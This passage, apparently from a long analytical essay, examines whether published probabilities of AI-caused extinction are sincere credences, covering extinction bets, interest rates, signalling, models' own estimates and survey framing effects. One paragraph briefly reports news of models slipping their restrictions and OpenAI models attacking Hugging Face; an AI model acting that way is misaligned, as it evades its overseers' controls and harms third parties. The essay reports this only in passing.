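The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a man in Britain who, during the solar eclipse of August 1999, bet that the world would end. He stood to win a million pounds, but he could not have collected the money if he had been right.

A ticket that pays $100 if AI kills everyone is worthless, because if the event happens, there will be nobody to pay or collect and nothing to buy. Whether people put extinction at 1% or 99%, they should pay nothing for the ticket and be willing to sell one for a penny. If credences were betting prices, everyone's credence in extinction would be zero.

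Changing the event on the ticket doesn't help. Suppose one ticket pays $100 in 2036 if a coin lands heads, and another pays $100 in 2036 whatever the coin does. Neither has any value after extinction. Ignoring risk aversion, two of the coin tickets are worth one of the others to you, whether your credence in extinction is 1% or 90%. Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, show more generally that the ratio between the prices of two assets that pay out on the same date depends only on what investors expect in worlds where the payout still has value. The probability of extinction cancels out, so it can affect only trades between money now and money later. Any scheme that pays forecasters for accuracy has the same problem if it pays them after the event.

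### Betting by loan

The usual solution is for the optimist to pay the worried person now, while the money is still useful, and for the worried person to repay a larger sum if the world survives. *Betting on bad futures* describes taking out a loan as a bet that the world will end soon, and issuing one as a bet that it won't.

To find fair terms, suppose the worried person receives *L* now and promises to repay *X* after *n* years if humanity is still around. Her credence in extinction before then is *p*. Let *r* be the annual interest that would make her indifferent between having money now and having it later if she were certain to survive. A sure repayment of *X* in *n* years would cost her *X*/(1 + *r*)^*n* in today's money. She expects to make the repayment with probability 1 − *p*, so she breaks even when

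$$L = \frac{(1-p)\,X}{(1+r)^n}, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad X = \frac{L(1+r)^n}{1-p}.$$

The next table shows the repayment on a $100 loan over four years, with *r* at 4%. The last column gives the interest rate at which an ordinary loan would require the same repayment.

| Credence in extinction within four years | Break-even repayment | Equivalent annual interest |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $117 | 4.0% |
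| 1% | $118 | 4.3% |
| 10% | $130 | 6.8% |
| 20% | $146 | 10.0% |

A 20% credence makes a visible difference, but a 1% credence adds little more than a dollar, and other uncertainties can easily have a larger effect. If the lender is sure the world will survive but thinks there is a 5% chance that the borrower won't pay, he will want $117/0.95, or about $123. An observer who sees them settle on $123 can't tell whether they are worried about extinction or default. Even misjudging *r* slightly, as 4.3% instead of 4%, has about the same effect as a 1% chance of extinction.

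The borrower is also more likely to default the more strongly she expects the world to end, because she has less reason to save for the repayment. The lender can ask her to lock up the $146 in advance, but then she gives up the use of $146 to get $100, which leaves her worse off than if she had not bet.

Even with better contracts, the two sides may end up bargaining over an interest rate, and their probabilities of extinction may hardly affect the terms. The formula gives the most the worried person should promise to repay if nobody else will lend to her. If her bank lends at 5%, she can borrow $100 now and repay $122 in four years, so she would be foolish to promise a sceptic $146, however frightened she is. The sceptic would probably have invested his $100 in something else that becomes worthless if everyone dies, so he can ignore extinction and ask only whether the bet pays better than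 bonds if everyone survives.

### The bets people have made

The best-known bet of this kind is between the economist Bryan Caplan and Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers to argue that AI would probably kill everyone. Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 in 2017, and Yudkowsky will pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, unless "nonaligned AI" has ended the world before 1 January 2030. Caplan's *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky* gives the terms, which Yudkowsky drafted. Caplan wins if biological humans are still alive on the Earth's surface at the deadline. He also wins if a particular person deliberately uses an AI to end the world in the way they intended, but not if someone builds an AI, releases it and a disaster follows. The debts pass to both men's heirs.

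Caplan described the deal as mainly a bet that real interest rates (rates after inflation) would stay below 5.5%, since at that rate $100 doubles by 2030 anyway. Under the formula, a borrower who repays twice the loan after thirteen years breaks even if they put the probability of extinction at about 35% when *r* is 2%, 17% when *r* is 4%, and almost nothing when *r* is 5.5%. So the bet gives at best a rough lower limit on Yudkowsky's credence, and that limit depends heavily on how patient we assume he is. Yudkowsky also gave another motive, perhaps as a joke. The terms required Caplan, who had never lost a public bet, to announce that Yudkowsky was trying to exploit this record to save the world.

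In 2026 Caplan found a second taker, Greg Colbourn. Caplan pays $250 up front, and Colbourn pays back $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world hasn't ended by the start of 2030 (*Another End-of-the-World Bet*, 2026). These terms are much harsher than Yudkowsky's, because the money has to double in under four years, a real interest rate of at least 19% a year. With *r* at 4%, Colbourn needs a credence of a little over 40% to break even. He may well have a credence that high, or he may think the publicity is worth the money.

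Hubinger should turn down the same offer. Even if all of a 10% risk fell within the next four years, he shouldn't promise more than $130 in return for $100, and Caplan wants $200. So we should expect someone who honestly puts the risk at 10% to refuse Caplan's terms.

### Should worried people be borrowing?

Caplan argues more broadly that he has never met anybody worried about AI who was borrowing massively to enjoy their final years, and that if such people took their view seriously "they obviously would so borrow".

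For most of the researchers who have given figures, it isn't obvious that the number can be read as betting odds. A 10% risk of dying, spread over ten years, adds about one percentage point to the interest rate a person would be willing to pay. Someone who wouldn't borrow at 8% for a holiday if she were sure of surviving might borrow at a little under 9% when facing that risk. She also has a 90% chance of being alive in ten years with the debt. The sensible response to a 10% credence is a slightly smaller pension contribution, which no outsider would notice.

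The challenge is stronger against estimates that put the risk very high or very soon. If Shlegeris's 20% within a year were entirely a risk of extinction, the formula with *r* at 4% would make a one-year loan look worthwhile at up to 30% interest, which is more than many credit cards charge. But his 20% also covered enslavement and a major war, and money might still matter a great deal to somebody living through a war. The formula also assumes that the hundredth extra dollar spent this year is worth as much as the first, but most people would run out of things they badly want to buy before reaching their credit limit. And a person who thinks the disaster is preventable may prefer to spend the year trying to prevent it, which is easier with a good reputation and sound finances.

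How much people save is also weak evidence of the probabilities they hold. *Bets on an Extreme Future* describes a hypothetical 20-year-old who doesn't save for retirement because they expect the economy as we know it to end in 2040. But most people with no savings just don't plan ahead. Someone might also stop saving because they expect a utopia in which everything is free, while someone who expects an enormous upheaval might save a lot in case their money is still worth something afterwards.

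Thomas said he would burn his equity for a 1% higher chance of survival. That is an offer to pay for a change in the probability, so it isn't a bet on extinction either. A person could make the same offer whether they put the risk at 5% or 50%, so it mostly shows how much Thomas values survival compared with being rich.

### What interest rates show

The market as a whole may give a clearer signal of beliefs than individuals' finances do. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* that real interest rates would rise if investors expected AI to transform the world soon, whether they expected it to go well or badly. People have less reason to save if they expect to be much richer or to die soon, and when people save less, borrowers have to offer higher rates.

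A standard approximation in economics shows both effects:

$$\text{real interest rate} \approx \rho + h + \gamma g.$$

Here ρ is people's ordinary impatience, *h* is the annual probability of extinction, *g* is the expected growth of consumption, and γ measures how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as people get richer. A 1% annual risk of extinction adds one percentage point to the interest rate. If γ is 2, an extra percentage point of expected growth adds two.

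When Chow and colleagues first posted the argument online, long-term real rates were far below what it would predict for a world expecting either outcome. They put the US ten-year real rate at 1.6%, and noted that Britain had sold a fifty-year inflation-linked bond at −2.4% in 2021. They concluded that either transformative AI was probably more than thirty years away or markets were badly wrong. Anyone who believed that markets were wrong could profit by borrowing, or by betting that real rates would rise.

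These rates predate most of the recent progress in AI, but the puzzle remains. In a March 2026 interview, the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*, Halperin was still explaining why Silicon Valley's growth expectations weren't showing up in interest rates.

Interest rates can't by themselves show how much people fear extinction, because a three-point rise could come from either a 3% annual risk of extinction or an extra 1.5 points of growth. Uncertainty about the future also lowers rates by making people save more as a precaution. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that "economic growth" isn't really one thing. Somebody who expects AI to produce a cure for ageing, for instance, has a new reason to save for it.

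Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, describes another way that expecting AI could raise interest rates, unrelated to danger. If a household's share of the future AI workforce depends on its wealth when the technology arrives, households will compete to own capital beforehand. In his model, this competition raises interest rates to between 10% and 16%, compared with about 3% without it. High rates therefore wouldn't show that investors were afraid, but his result makes the low rates harder to explain if investors expect that kind of AI soon.

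Andrews and Farboodi looked at how US government bond yields moved around 30 major AI releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields fell by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. They should have risen if investors saw each new model as a step towards explosive growth or extinction. The falls were concentrated around the releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus expected general AI sooner. In the simplest model, an average release lowered either the annual growth investors expected, by about 0.05 percentage points, or the annual probability they gave to an extreme outcome, such as extinction or an end to scarcity, by about 0.1 points. It would be strange if faster AI progress had reassured investors about extinction, and Andrews and Farboodi discuss several alternatives. AI may enrich households that save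 a lot and want safe bonds, or it may improve the government's finances and so make its debt safer. Their data can't show which explanation is right. The results suggest that investors take the technology seriously, but they don't clearly show how likely investors think a disaster is.

Even if we could read the market's estimate of the risk perfectly from prices, we would learn little about what Hubinger or Nanda believes. Bond prices reflect the views of people with a lot of money to invest, and a few thousand worried researchers could all sell their bonds without noticeably moving prices. The researchers also can't count on profiting from the market's mistake. A bet on rising interest rates pays off only if other investors become worried while there is still time to spend the winnings, which won't happen if extinction comes without much warning. Shorting AI companies is worse, since their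 shares might keep rising until extinction.

### What a refusal to bet shows

A refusal to bet is weak evidence of insincerity, and it is weaker when the stated probability is lower. Suppose a researcher says that extinction by 2030 is 90% likely. She has good credit and no dependants, yet she turns down cheap long-term loans and pays the maximum into a pension she can't touch until 2060. Her choices call for an explanation, though she might have a good one. The same choices would need no explanation if she had said 10%.

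Accepting a bet is better evidence, at least if losing would hurt and the person gains little from the publicity. It gives only a lower limit on their credence, and for extinction, calculating that limit requires guessing how patient they are and how easily they can borrow. People who bet to test each other's views will usually learn more from events after which everyone can still pay, as MacAskill and Moll did with economic growth. But that tests a forecast about growth, which can be right even if the person who made it is badly wrong about the risk of extinction.

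## Are the numbers signals to an audience?

People make predictions for many reasons besides helping somebody decide what to do. In *The problem with P(doom)*, the economist Tim Harford (2026) lists small talk, attention, reputation and, in one case, survival. King Louis XI of France had decided to execute his astrologer, but first asked the man to predict his own death. The astrologer saved his own life by replying that he would die three days before the king. Harford asks whether the "ritual exchange" of p(doom) estimates is a good way to start a serious conversation about AI.

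Someone who calls a researcher's p(doom) "just a signal" could be making any of four claims. The researcher may be showing which group they belong to, trying to alarm or reassure an audience, or repeating a figure they heard somewhere. The researcher may also sincerely believe the number, even though it works as a signal. Critics often fail to distinguish these claims, although only some of the claims imply dishonesty.

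### Belonging to a group

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) mainly question whether the estimates are reliable. But they also describe the AI safety community as insular, with a deafening echo chamber, and suspect that people in it now give a high p(doom) partly to show that they belong and are committed to the cause.

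Some people inside that community agree. In *There's a new chart template that is better than "P(doom)"*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, a user named Isaac calls the term a shibboleth and complains that many people use a high figure to show they belong to the ingroup. Isaac also roughly recalls a Twitter joke that people whose p(doom) is too low can now lose their place in the "cuddle pile".

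A high average among safety researchers is poor evidence of this kind of signalling, because two more innocent processes could also produce it. People who think AI will probably kill everyone have a reason to work on preventing it, so we should expect safety researchers to give high numbers even if none of them cares what the others think. And someone who spends years among worried colleagues may sincerely come to share their worry. Narayanan and Kapoor mention both processes as reasons to think the estimates are too high.

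Researchers can also give low numbers to show that they belong to a group. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey in which researchers mostly didn't seem concerned about extinction and wrote instead about problems such as hype, bias and privacy. In a department of people with similar views, a researcher who says "basically zero" may be fitting in just as much as one who says "40%" at a safety conference.

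### Alarm, reassurance and marketing

In September, the more popular accusation was that the warnings were advertising. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) argues that insiders who talk of human extinction are really telling people how important their work is and why it deserves unprecedented investment. Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, uses "criti-hype" for exaggerated self-criticism that promotes the power of a technology.

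Michael Serazio (2026), in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, gives the best explanation of why anyone would sell a product by saying that it could kill the customer. AI companies have taken in enormous sums on the promise of an extraordinarily powerful technology, and nothing sounds more powerful than a technology that could end civilisation. Serazio writes that if AI can do that, "it can surely handle some work emails on your behalf".

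Coxon replied that insiders instead understate their concern in public. In his resignation thread, quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), he wrote that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible", and that he heard the same people express fear in private. Marks added that more senior employees at AI companies are generally more concerned. Axios' reporters had been talking to dozens of insiders for months and found them "increasingly spooked". If Coxon is right, some publicly stated probabilities are too low and are meant to reassure.

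This is fairly good evidence against the idea that AI researchers frighten investors in public but dismiss the risk in private. It is weaker evidence against signalling to a group, because colleagues are also an audience. A researcher at a company that prides itself on safety may gain more respect by sounding worried to colleagues than on television.

In its share prospectus, published on 26 October, Anthropic warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. The company also warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident, a statement that would be out of place in an advertisement. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, puts the risk section at 69,800 words, against 15,600 in Meta's filing.

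Anthropic's prospectus shows that the company was willing to warn of extinction in a document with legal consequences, but it can't confirm Amodei's number or anyone else's. Companies list risks partly to protect themselves if investors later sue, so a lawyer has reason to include extinction whether the board thinks the probability is 0.1% or 25%.

A motive to exaggerate makes a statement less informative, even though it doesn't show that anyone exaggerated. Suppose researchers who believe the risk is above 10% say so publicly 60% of the time, and those who don't believe it say so 5% of the time. Hearing the claim should then multiply our odds that the speaker believes it by 12. If commercial pressure raised the 5% to 30%, the claim would only double the odds.

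### Sincere numbers that work as signals anyway

Serazio says that Coxon's and Amodei's warnings are part of the sales pitch, "intentional or not", but he doesn't accuse either of them of lying. Kirsten Korosec of TechCrunch made a similar argument in a discussion covered by the Chinese news site ifeng in *AI公司频频警告人类末日，真担忧还是另一种炫技？* (2026). She thought that many of the researchers and executives were really worried, but that each story of a model slipping its restrictions also showed off what the model could do. Investors might even value a company more highly because its products seemed dangerous. Her colleague Sean O'Kane was less convinced. He thought the recent incidents, including the attack by OpenAI's models on the website Hugging Face, looked more like companies failing to understand their own systems than like polished publicity.

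On Korosec's argument, researchers' warnings can be sincere and still benefit their company, just as a restaurant owner's sincere praise of her own restaurant can bring in customers. This explains why companies may tolerate alarming posts from their staff, but it doesn't explain why the staff believe the warnings or establish whether they are true.

A sincere estimate can also sound more authoritative than it should. In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, Amanda Shendruk (2026) argues that "10%" sounds like a measurement but is really "a hunch with a percent sign". She writes that no data support the number, so listeners are asked to trust the speaker's reputation instead of a method. Her list of well-known people's estimates includes ">0%" from Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, which hardly anyone could dispute. Details are also easily lost when a famous number is repeated. Shendruk gives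 the deadline for Hubinger's ">10%" as 2030, but he said "within the next decade".

Shendruk is right that the numbers get their authority from the people who give them. Trusting a weather forecaster with a good track record is reasonable, but nobody has a track record of forecasting human extinction.

Speakers also can't control how audiences interpret their numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor recall that Lina Khan, when she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. This bewildered experts, and Narayanan and Kapoor would reserve the label for people about a thousand times less worried. Similarly, Axios found that people inside AI companies may use 10% as shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a new technology, while outsiders hear a safety alarm. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that experts are turning vague fears into numbers,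 that policymakers then turn those numbers back into vague fears, and that everybody would do better to drop the numbers.

The usual defence of giving numbers is that people find disagreements faster with numbers than with adjectives. Two people can agree that the risk is "serious" without realising that one means 2% and the other 60%. A commenter in the forum discussion recalls a related point from Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. Most people argue by default about whether AI will kill us, yes or no, so a debate about where the risk lies between 0% and 100% is an improvement. This seems right for two people who can ask each other what they mean, but it is much less clear that it holds when millions of strangers see a number in a screenshot.

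### Figures in circulation

Hinton told the BBC that a p(doom) of 10% was "not unreasonable", and then, as Harford notes, that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". Anyone who agrees with both remarks and is asked for a number in an interview may well give one that other respectable people have used.

Narayanan and Kapoor describe how this could happen even among careful forecasters. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a months-long tournament on existential risks. Nobody could check forecasts about the year 2100, so the tournament rewarded people for predicting what other forecasters would say. The institute then published the medians. In a repeat of the tournament, the easiest way to predict the others would be to start from those medians and adjust a little. The range of answers would narrow, and the experts would seem to be converging on the truth.

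Jones writes that "we all love a nice round number" and accuses journalists of repeating 10%, 20% and 30% without asking for evidence. Round numbers are weak evidence of copying, because people also round when their beliefs are vague. A more specific sign of copying would be a jump in the share of people who say 10% after a famous person says it, with no similar jump at 5% or 20%.

The clearest case of a number spreading without independent judgment comes from language models. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, put a standard survey question to 241 models from 33 developers. The question, which gives no date, asks for the probability that future AI advances will cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Kauk asked each model five times at each of its reasoning settings, and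 compared the answers at the default settings with those 1,321 AI researchers gave to the same question in a 2023 survey.

| | Language models | AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 10.0% | 5% |
| Mean | 10.2% | 16.2% |
| Middle 90% of answers | 3.5% to 15.8% | 0% to 70% |
| Standard deviation (spread) | 4.6 points | 23.0 points |

Kauk thinks the models probably reproduce an average of what people have written, shaped by how developers train them to respond. The models mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources in the short explanations for 18% of their answers. Newer models also agreed with each other more closely than older ones did. The 241 answers are therefore much weaker evidence for 10% than 241 independent estimates would be.

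Copying may not fully explain the models' figures. More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher figures, rising from about 7% for a typical model at the cheap end to 13% at the expensive end. Kauk leaves open whether some models are starting to draw on knowledge of their own abilities. The models' 10% also applies only to the question Kauk asked. Harford describes the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project whose AI forecasters put the chance of AI killing roughly a billion people by 2050 at under 5%. The two results are compatible, because a takeover that killed few people, or one in 2080, would count only for Kauk's question.

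Kauk's results don't show that researchers who say 10% picked up the figure the same way the models did. The researchers' answers varied five times as much as the models', and at least half of the researchers gave 5% or less, which we wouldn't expect if they were all repeating one famous figure. They might still be repeating different figures from different circles. The models also have more in common with each other than the researchers do, since their training texts overlap heavily, and averaging five runs per model removes some of the variation. Every model that gave a number also gave a sensible-sounding justification, so a paragraph of reasons under a researcher's estimate doesn't prove that the reasons came before the number.

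### How to tell the explanations apart

A number that someone chose for its effect on an audience should change when they answer anonymously. An anonymous survey probably wouldn't reveal copying, though, because someone who got 10% from a podcast would still write 10%. To detect copying, an interviewer would have to ask people before they had heard anyone else's figure, or show a famous estimate to a random half of them and see whether that half gave answers closer to it.

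When a researcher gives up something valuable over safety, that is good evidence that their warnings are not cynical. Coxon gave up Anthropic shares that would have started to vest two months later, and told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He still owns shares in OpenAI, which would presumably also benefit if talk of extinction makes AI companies look more valuable. But few people would give up a job like his to help a previous employer. Fortune (2026) counted his departure and the posts that followed as at least the fifth notable resignation or mass statement over safety at the leading AI companies since 2023.

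Resigning shows that a researcher is sincere about their stated probability, but not how they arrived at it. People make large sacrifices out of loyalty to a group, or for beliefs they absorbed from colleagues without much thought. We also can't infer much from resignations about the researchers who stayed. Hubinger, for example, may have kept his job because he thinks he can reduce the risk from inside.

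Political scientists have studied insincere answers far more thoroughly, under the name "expressive responding". Democrats and Republicans disagree in surveys even about plain facts, and political scientists wondered whether respondents believed their answers or were just showing support for their side. In one study, people looked at photographs of the crowds at Barack Obama's and Donald Trump's inaugurations and said which was larger. About 15% of Republicans picked Trump's crowd, which was visibly smaller, compared with 4% of Democrats.

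*Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics* (Bullock, Gerber and colleagues, 2013) tested for partisan cheering by rewarding correct answers. In October 2008, 419 Democrats and Republicans answered questions about matters such as casualties in Iraq, with 20 seconds for each. A random half received an entry in a draw for a $200 gift certificate for every correct answer. On a scale from 0 (the most Republican answer) to 1 (the most Democratic), the average gap between the parties was 0.118 without the prize and 0.053 with it, a fall of 55%. An incentive worth perhaps 17 cents a question therefore removed much of the apparent disagreement.

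Their model shows why payment doesn't remove all of it. Suppose a question has two answers, and a respondent gives the one that flatters her party a probability *p* of being true. She values honesty, and she also gets some pleasure *c* from cheering. Without payment, she gives the flattering answer whenever

$$p + c \ge 1 - p, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad c \ge 1-2p.$$

A payment worth *I* for a correct answer raises the threshold to (1 + *I*)(1 − 2*p*). If she thinks the flattering answer is only 30% likely to be true, a payment with *I* = 1 doubles the pleasure she needs, from 0.4 to 0.8. But if she has no idea and *p* is 50%, the threshold is zero however large the payment. She loses nothing by giving the flattering answer, since no other answer is more likely to win her the money.

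In a second experiment in 2012, Bullock and colleagues therefore also paid some people a smaller amount for admitting that they didn't know. Paying only for correct answers cut the gap by about 60%, and paying for both cut it by about 80%.

Later studies mostly found smaller effects. PoliSciData's *Partisan 'Cheerleading' Accounts For About a Quarter of Survey Bias* summarises Matthew Graham's reanalysis of 44 of them. On average, payments, requests for honesty and similar methods removed about a quarter of the gap between the parties, and payment alone removed about a third. Even a third may overstate the amount of lying, because someone with money at stake might simply think harder and remember facts that don't suit their party.

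All these questions had known answers, but a risk estimate is a forecast. Rholes and Wabitsch (2026) offer a closer comparison in *When Talk Isn't Cheap*. They collected 2,017 forecasts of US inflation over the following year, in one round before Trump's return to office and one after. Some people received a fixed $4 a year later, and others received up to $10 depending on their accuracy. Without payment for accuracy, Democrats' average forecast rose from 1.7% to 11.6% when the presidency changed hands, and Republicans' fell from 6.0% to −2.1%. Paying for accuracy reduced the difference between the two parties' forecasts by about 70%.

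Nobody seems to have run an experiment like this on AI researchers. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field 2025) surveyed AI experts without collecting personal information, which removes one reason to pose. But measuring the effect of an audience would require randomly assigning some respondents to answer under their own names. The 2023 survey's median of 5% is lower than most figures researchers have given publicly, but that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of an audience either, because people who volunteer a number on X are probably more worried than the average survey respondent. The 2022 tournament did offer money, including for persuading other participants, and few people changed their minds. That fits sincere disagreement, but without an unpaid comparison group, nobody can say how much of the disagreement was cheering for a side.

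Paying researchers for accuracy about extinction would be useless, for the same reason that they can't bet on it. Someone could pay them for forecasts about the coming year, such as the number of serious AI incidents, and see whether the forecasts of worried and sceptical researchers moved closer together. Even if they stayed apart, the researchers' extinction figures could still be partly for show, because payment has the least effect on people who have no idea of the answer. It may be more useful to copy the payment for "don't know". Wolfe, at OpenAI, wrote in September that he didn't know his probability of literal extinction. A survey that paid researchers a little for that answer would show how many of the round numbers come from people who don't really have a probability in mind.

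## How far does the wording of the question move the answer?

Someone who has no probability in mind has to make one up when an interviewer asks, and small details of the question can affect the number they give. Psychologists call it a framing effect when the wording of a question, rather than its content, changes the answer.

Changing the wording of a question sometimes changes its meaning, so a different answer isn't always a framing effect. Adding "by 2036" to a question about extinction, for example, should lower a careful person's answer. The clearest evidence of framing comes from pairs of questions where logic determines how the answers should compare, because both are about the same event or because one event includes the other.

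### Percentages and odds

The largest reported effect of wording comes from a survey of the public that the Forecasting Research Institute ran alongside its 2022 tournament. The institute asked 912 college graduates to give the probability of various disasters by 2100 as a percentage. The median answer was 5% for human extinction from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI. The 2% looked plausible because it fell between the medians of the tournament's superforecasters and its AI experts.

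The researchers then asked the same people again in a different format, as the institute's research director explains in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). They first showed a list of events with known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person dying from lightning in their lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). People then filled in the X in "a 1-in-X chance". The median for extinction from any cause fell to 1 in 15 million, and the median for AI-caused extinction to 1 in 30 million.

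The same people's estimate of the chance of extinction from AI had fallen from 2%, or 1 in 50, to 1 in 30 million, a factor of 600,000. In a world of 8 billion people, the first figure means 160 million expected deaths and the second about 270. A government that took these figures literally would treat the first as an emergency and could reasonably ignore the second.

Anchoring is the obvious explanation. When people are unsure of a number, they tend to start from one they have just seen and adjust too little. In an experiment from the 1970s, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune that they had rigged to stop at 10 or 65, then asked people what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median guess was 25% among those who had seen 10 and 45% among those who had seen 65.

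The list of rare events gave the survey's respondents very small numbers to start from. But percentages can also anchor answers, because they make people think of whole numbers between 0 and 100. On that scale, 1% feels like the bottom, even though an event with a 1% chance is 3,000 times more likely than death by lightning.

In a follow-up, the researchers removed the rarest events from the list, and several people chose the lowest probability left. They seem to have been giving a ranking, with AI extinction as unlikely as the least likely event listed. Karger thinks this could mean they were badly calibrated, or that they were just trying to say "very low".

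Examples can also make people more accurate. During the interview, Karger asked the host, Luisa Rodriguez, for the chance that an American dies from a bee or wasp sting. She guessed less than one in a million. When he told her the figure for lightning, she reasoned that sting deaths were probably more common than lightning deaths and raised her guess to 1 in 70,000. The right answer is about 1 in 50,000. The comparison helped because she knew a little about both stings and lightning. Comparing AI with lightning is much less informative, since nobody knows which risk is higher or by how much.

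The experiment also changed both the format and the examples. To separate their effects, researchers could give one group the rare events as percentages (0.0003% for lightning) and another group odds with everyday examples, such as a 1 in 6 chance of rolling a five. The respondents had also answered once already, and some may have taken the new list as a hint that their first answers were too high.

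The effect is probably smaller among experts, since most of the tournament's experts had thought about these risks beforehand and superforecasters have a lot of practice with probabilities. But when Karger gave the interview, the institute hadn't tried the odds format on either group.

The most direct argument that AI researchers mean the probabilities they give comes from AI Impacts, a Berkeley organisation that has surveyed them since 2016. In its *FAQ*, Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, responds to the suggestion that "5%" is a clumsy way of saying "one in a million". She argues that someone with such a tiny number in mind who felt obliged to enter a whole number would choose 0 or 1, and that many researchers gave 10% or 50%, which are even harder to explain by rounding. Researchers who had thought a lot about the effects of very advanced AI also gave similar or slightly higher figures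 than those who hadn't.

The last of these points is the strongest. People who have thought about AI risk for years have probably come across other rare events, and if seeing lists of rare events always made people abandon their estimates, those who had thought most should give the lowest numbers. The point about whole numbers is weaker. The public's original medians, 2% and 5%, weren't 0 or 1 either, and they still fell sharply. Most of those people probably had neither 2% nor 1 in 30 million in mind before the researchers contacted them.

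A smaller effect could still be very large. If the odds format lowered experts' estimates by a factor of only 1,000, a 5% chance would become 1 in 20,000.

### Fifty-fifty

People often say "fifty-fifty" when they mean "I don't know". In surveys this produces an excess of answers at exactly 50%, which psychologists call the fifty-fifty blip. In an experiment with 1,202 people, Mandel and Irwin (2023) compared probabilities expressed in words, in numbers and in both, and found that the blip was smaller when numbers were present.

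The blip affects means much more than medians. Suppose 90 people put the risk at 5%, and another ten have no idea and write 50%. The median is still 5%, but the mean is 9.5%, and more than half of that comes from the ten people who weren't making an estimate. The blip may explain part of the gap between the median (5%) and the mean (16.2%) in the 2023 survey of AI researchers that Kauk used for comparison, though some of the gap must come from researchers who are very worried.

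Someone who calls an outcome "a coin flip" may mean that its probability is 50% or that they can't tell how likely it is. Jurkovic and Christiano both used the image for their estimates of what happens if nobody slows AI development. They may well have meant 50%, but a listener who hears only "it's a coin flip" can't be sure.

### Naming a cause

The best evidence on how wording affects researchers' answers comes from AI Impacts' 2023 survey, which Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues describe in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. In October 2023, 2,778 people who had recently published at one of six leading AI venues answered the survey. It randomly gave each person one of three versions of a question about extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Nearly everyone also answered a more general question about the long-run impact of machines that can do every task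 better and more cheaply than humans. This question asked them to assume that somebody would build such machines and to divide 100% among five outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad".

| Event in question | Answers | Median | Share giving 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Humans' inability to control AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 51% |
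| AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |
| The long-run impact is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |

The median estimate for extinction through loss of control was twice the median for extinction from AI in general, even though the first is one form of the second and so can't be more likely. Different people answered the two questions, so no individual contradicted themselves, but random groups of this size should have similar beliefs.

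The doubling overstates the difference between the groups, because researchers mostly give round numbers and hardly anyone says 7%. If slightly under half of a group says 10% or more, the median can be 5%, and if slightly over half does, the median is 10%. The two groups in the last column differ by only four percentage points, which could be chance. The wording probably has a small real effect, since the same pattern appeared in AI Impacts' 2022 survey, though that survey had only about 150 people per question.

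A median can also stay the same when the answers change. The median probability for an "extremely bad" outcome was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023, but between 2022 and 2023 the share of researchers who put it at 10% or more fell from 48% to 38%, and the mean fell from 14% to 9%.

Tversky and the psychologist Derek Koehler proposed an explanation for results like the loss-of-control one in 1994. According to their support theory, people judge the probability of a *description* of an event, by how much evidence for it comes to mind. If *s*(A) is the support for description A, and B describes the alternative, the judged probability of A is

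$$P(A,B) = \frac{s(A)}{s(A)+s(B)}.$$

Describing an event in parts usually brings more to mind than describing it as a whole. If A covers two separate possibilities, A₁ and A₂, then

$$s(A) \le s(A_1 \text{ or } A_2) \le s(A_1) + s(A_2).$$

In one of their experiments, Stanford students gave an average probability of 58% that a random death was due to natural causes. Other students judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and their averages added up to 73%. The list reminded people of causes that the phrase "natural causes" hadn't brought to mind.

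The wording "AI advances cause extinction" leaves respondents to imagine how extinction might happen, while "humans' inability to control AI" gives them a specific scenario. A vivid enough scenario can make one part of an event seem more likely than the whole event.

Support theory may also explain why the mean answer in the table's last row was only 9%, against 16.2% for the question about AI advances in general. If anything, it should have been higher, because respondents had to assume that the machines would exist, and because "extremely bad" covers more than extinction and disempowerment. But this question also split the alternative into four outcomes, where the other left it as a vague "no extinction", and respondents had to divide 100% among those four and "extremely bad". In the formula, naming these outcomes raises *s*(B) and so lowers P(A,B). Grace and colleagues didn't design the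 survey to test this, so it is only one possible explanation.

Without saying anything false, an interviewer could therefore push the number up by describing three ways for AI to kill everyone and asking for the chance that any of them happens, or push it down by describing three ways for things to turn out fine.

### Tasks, jobs and dates

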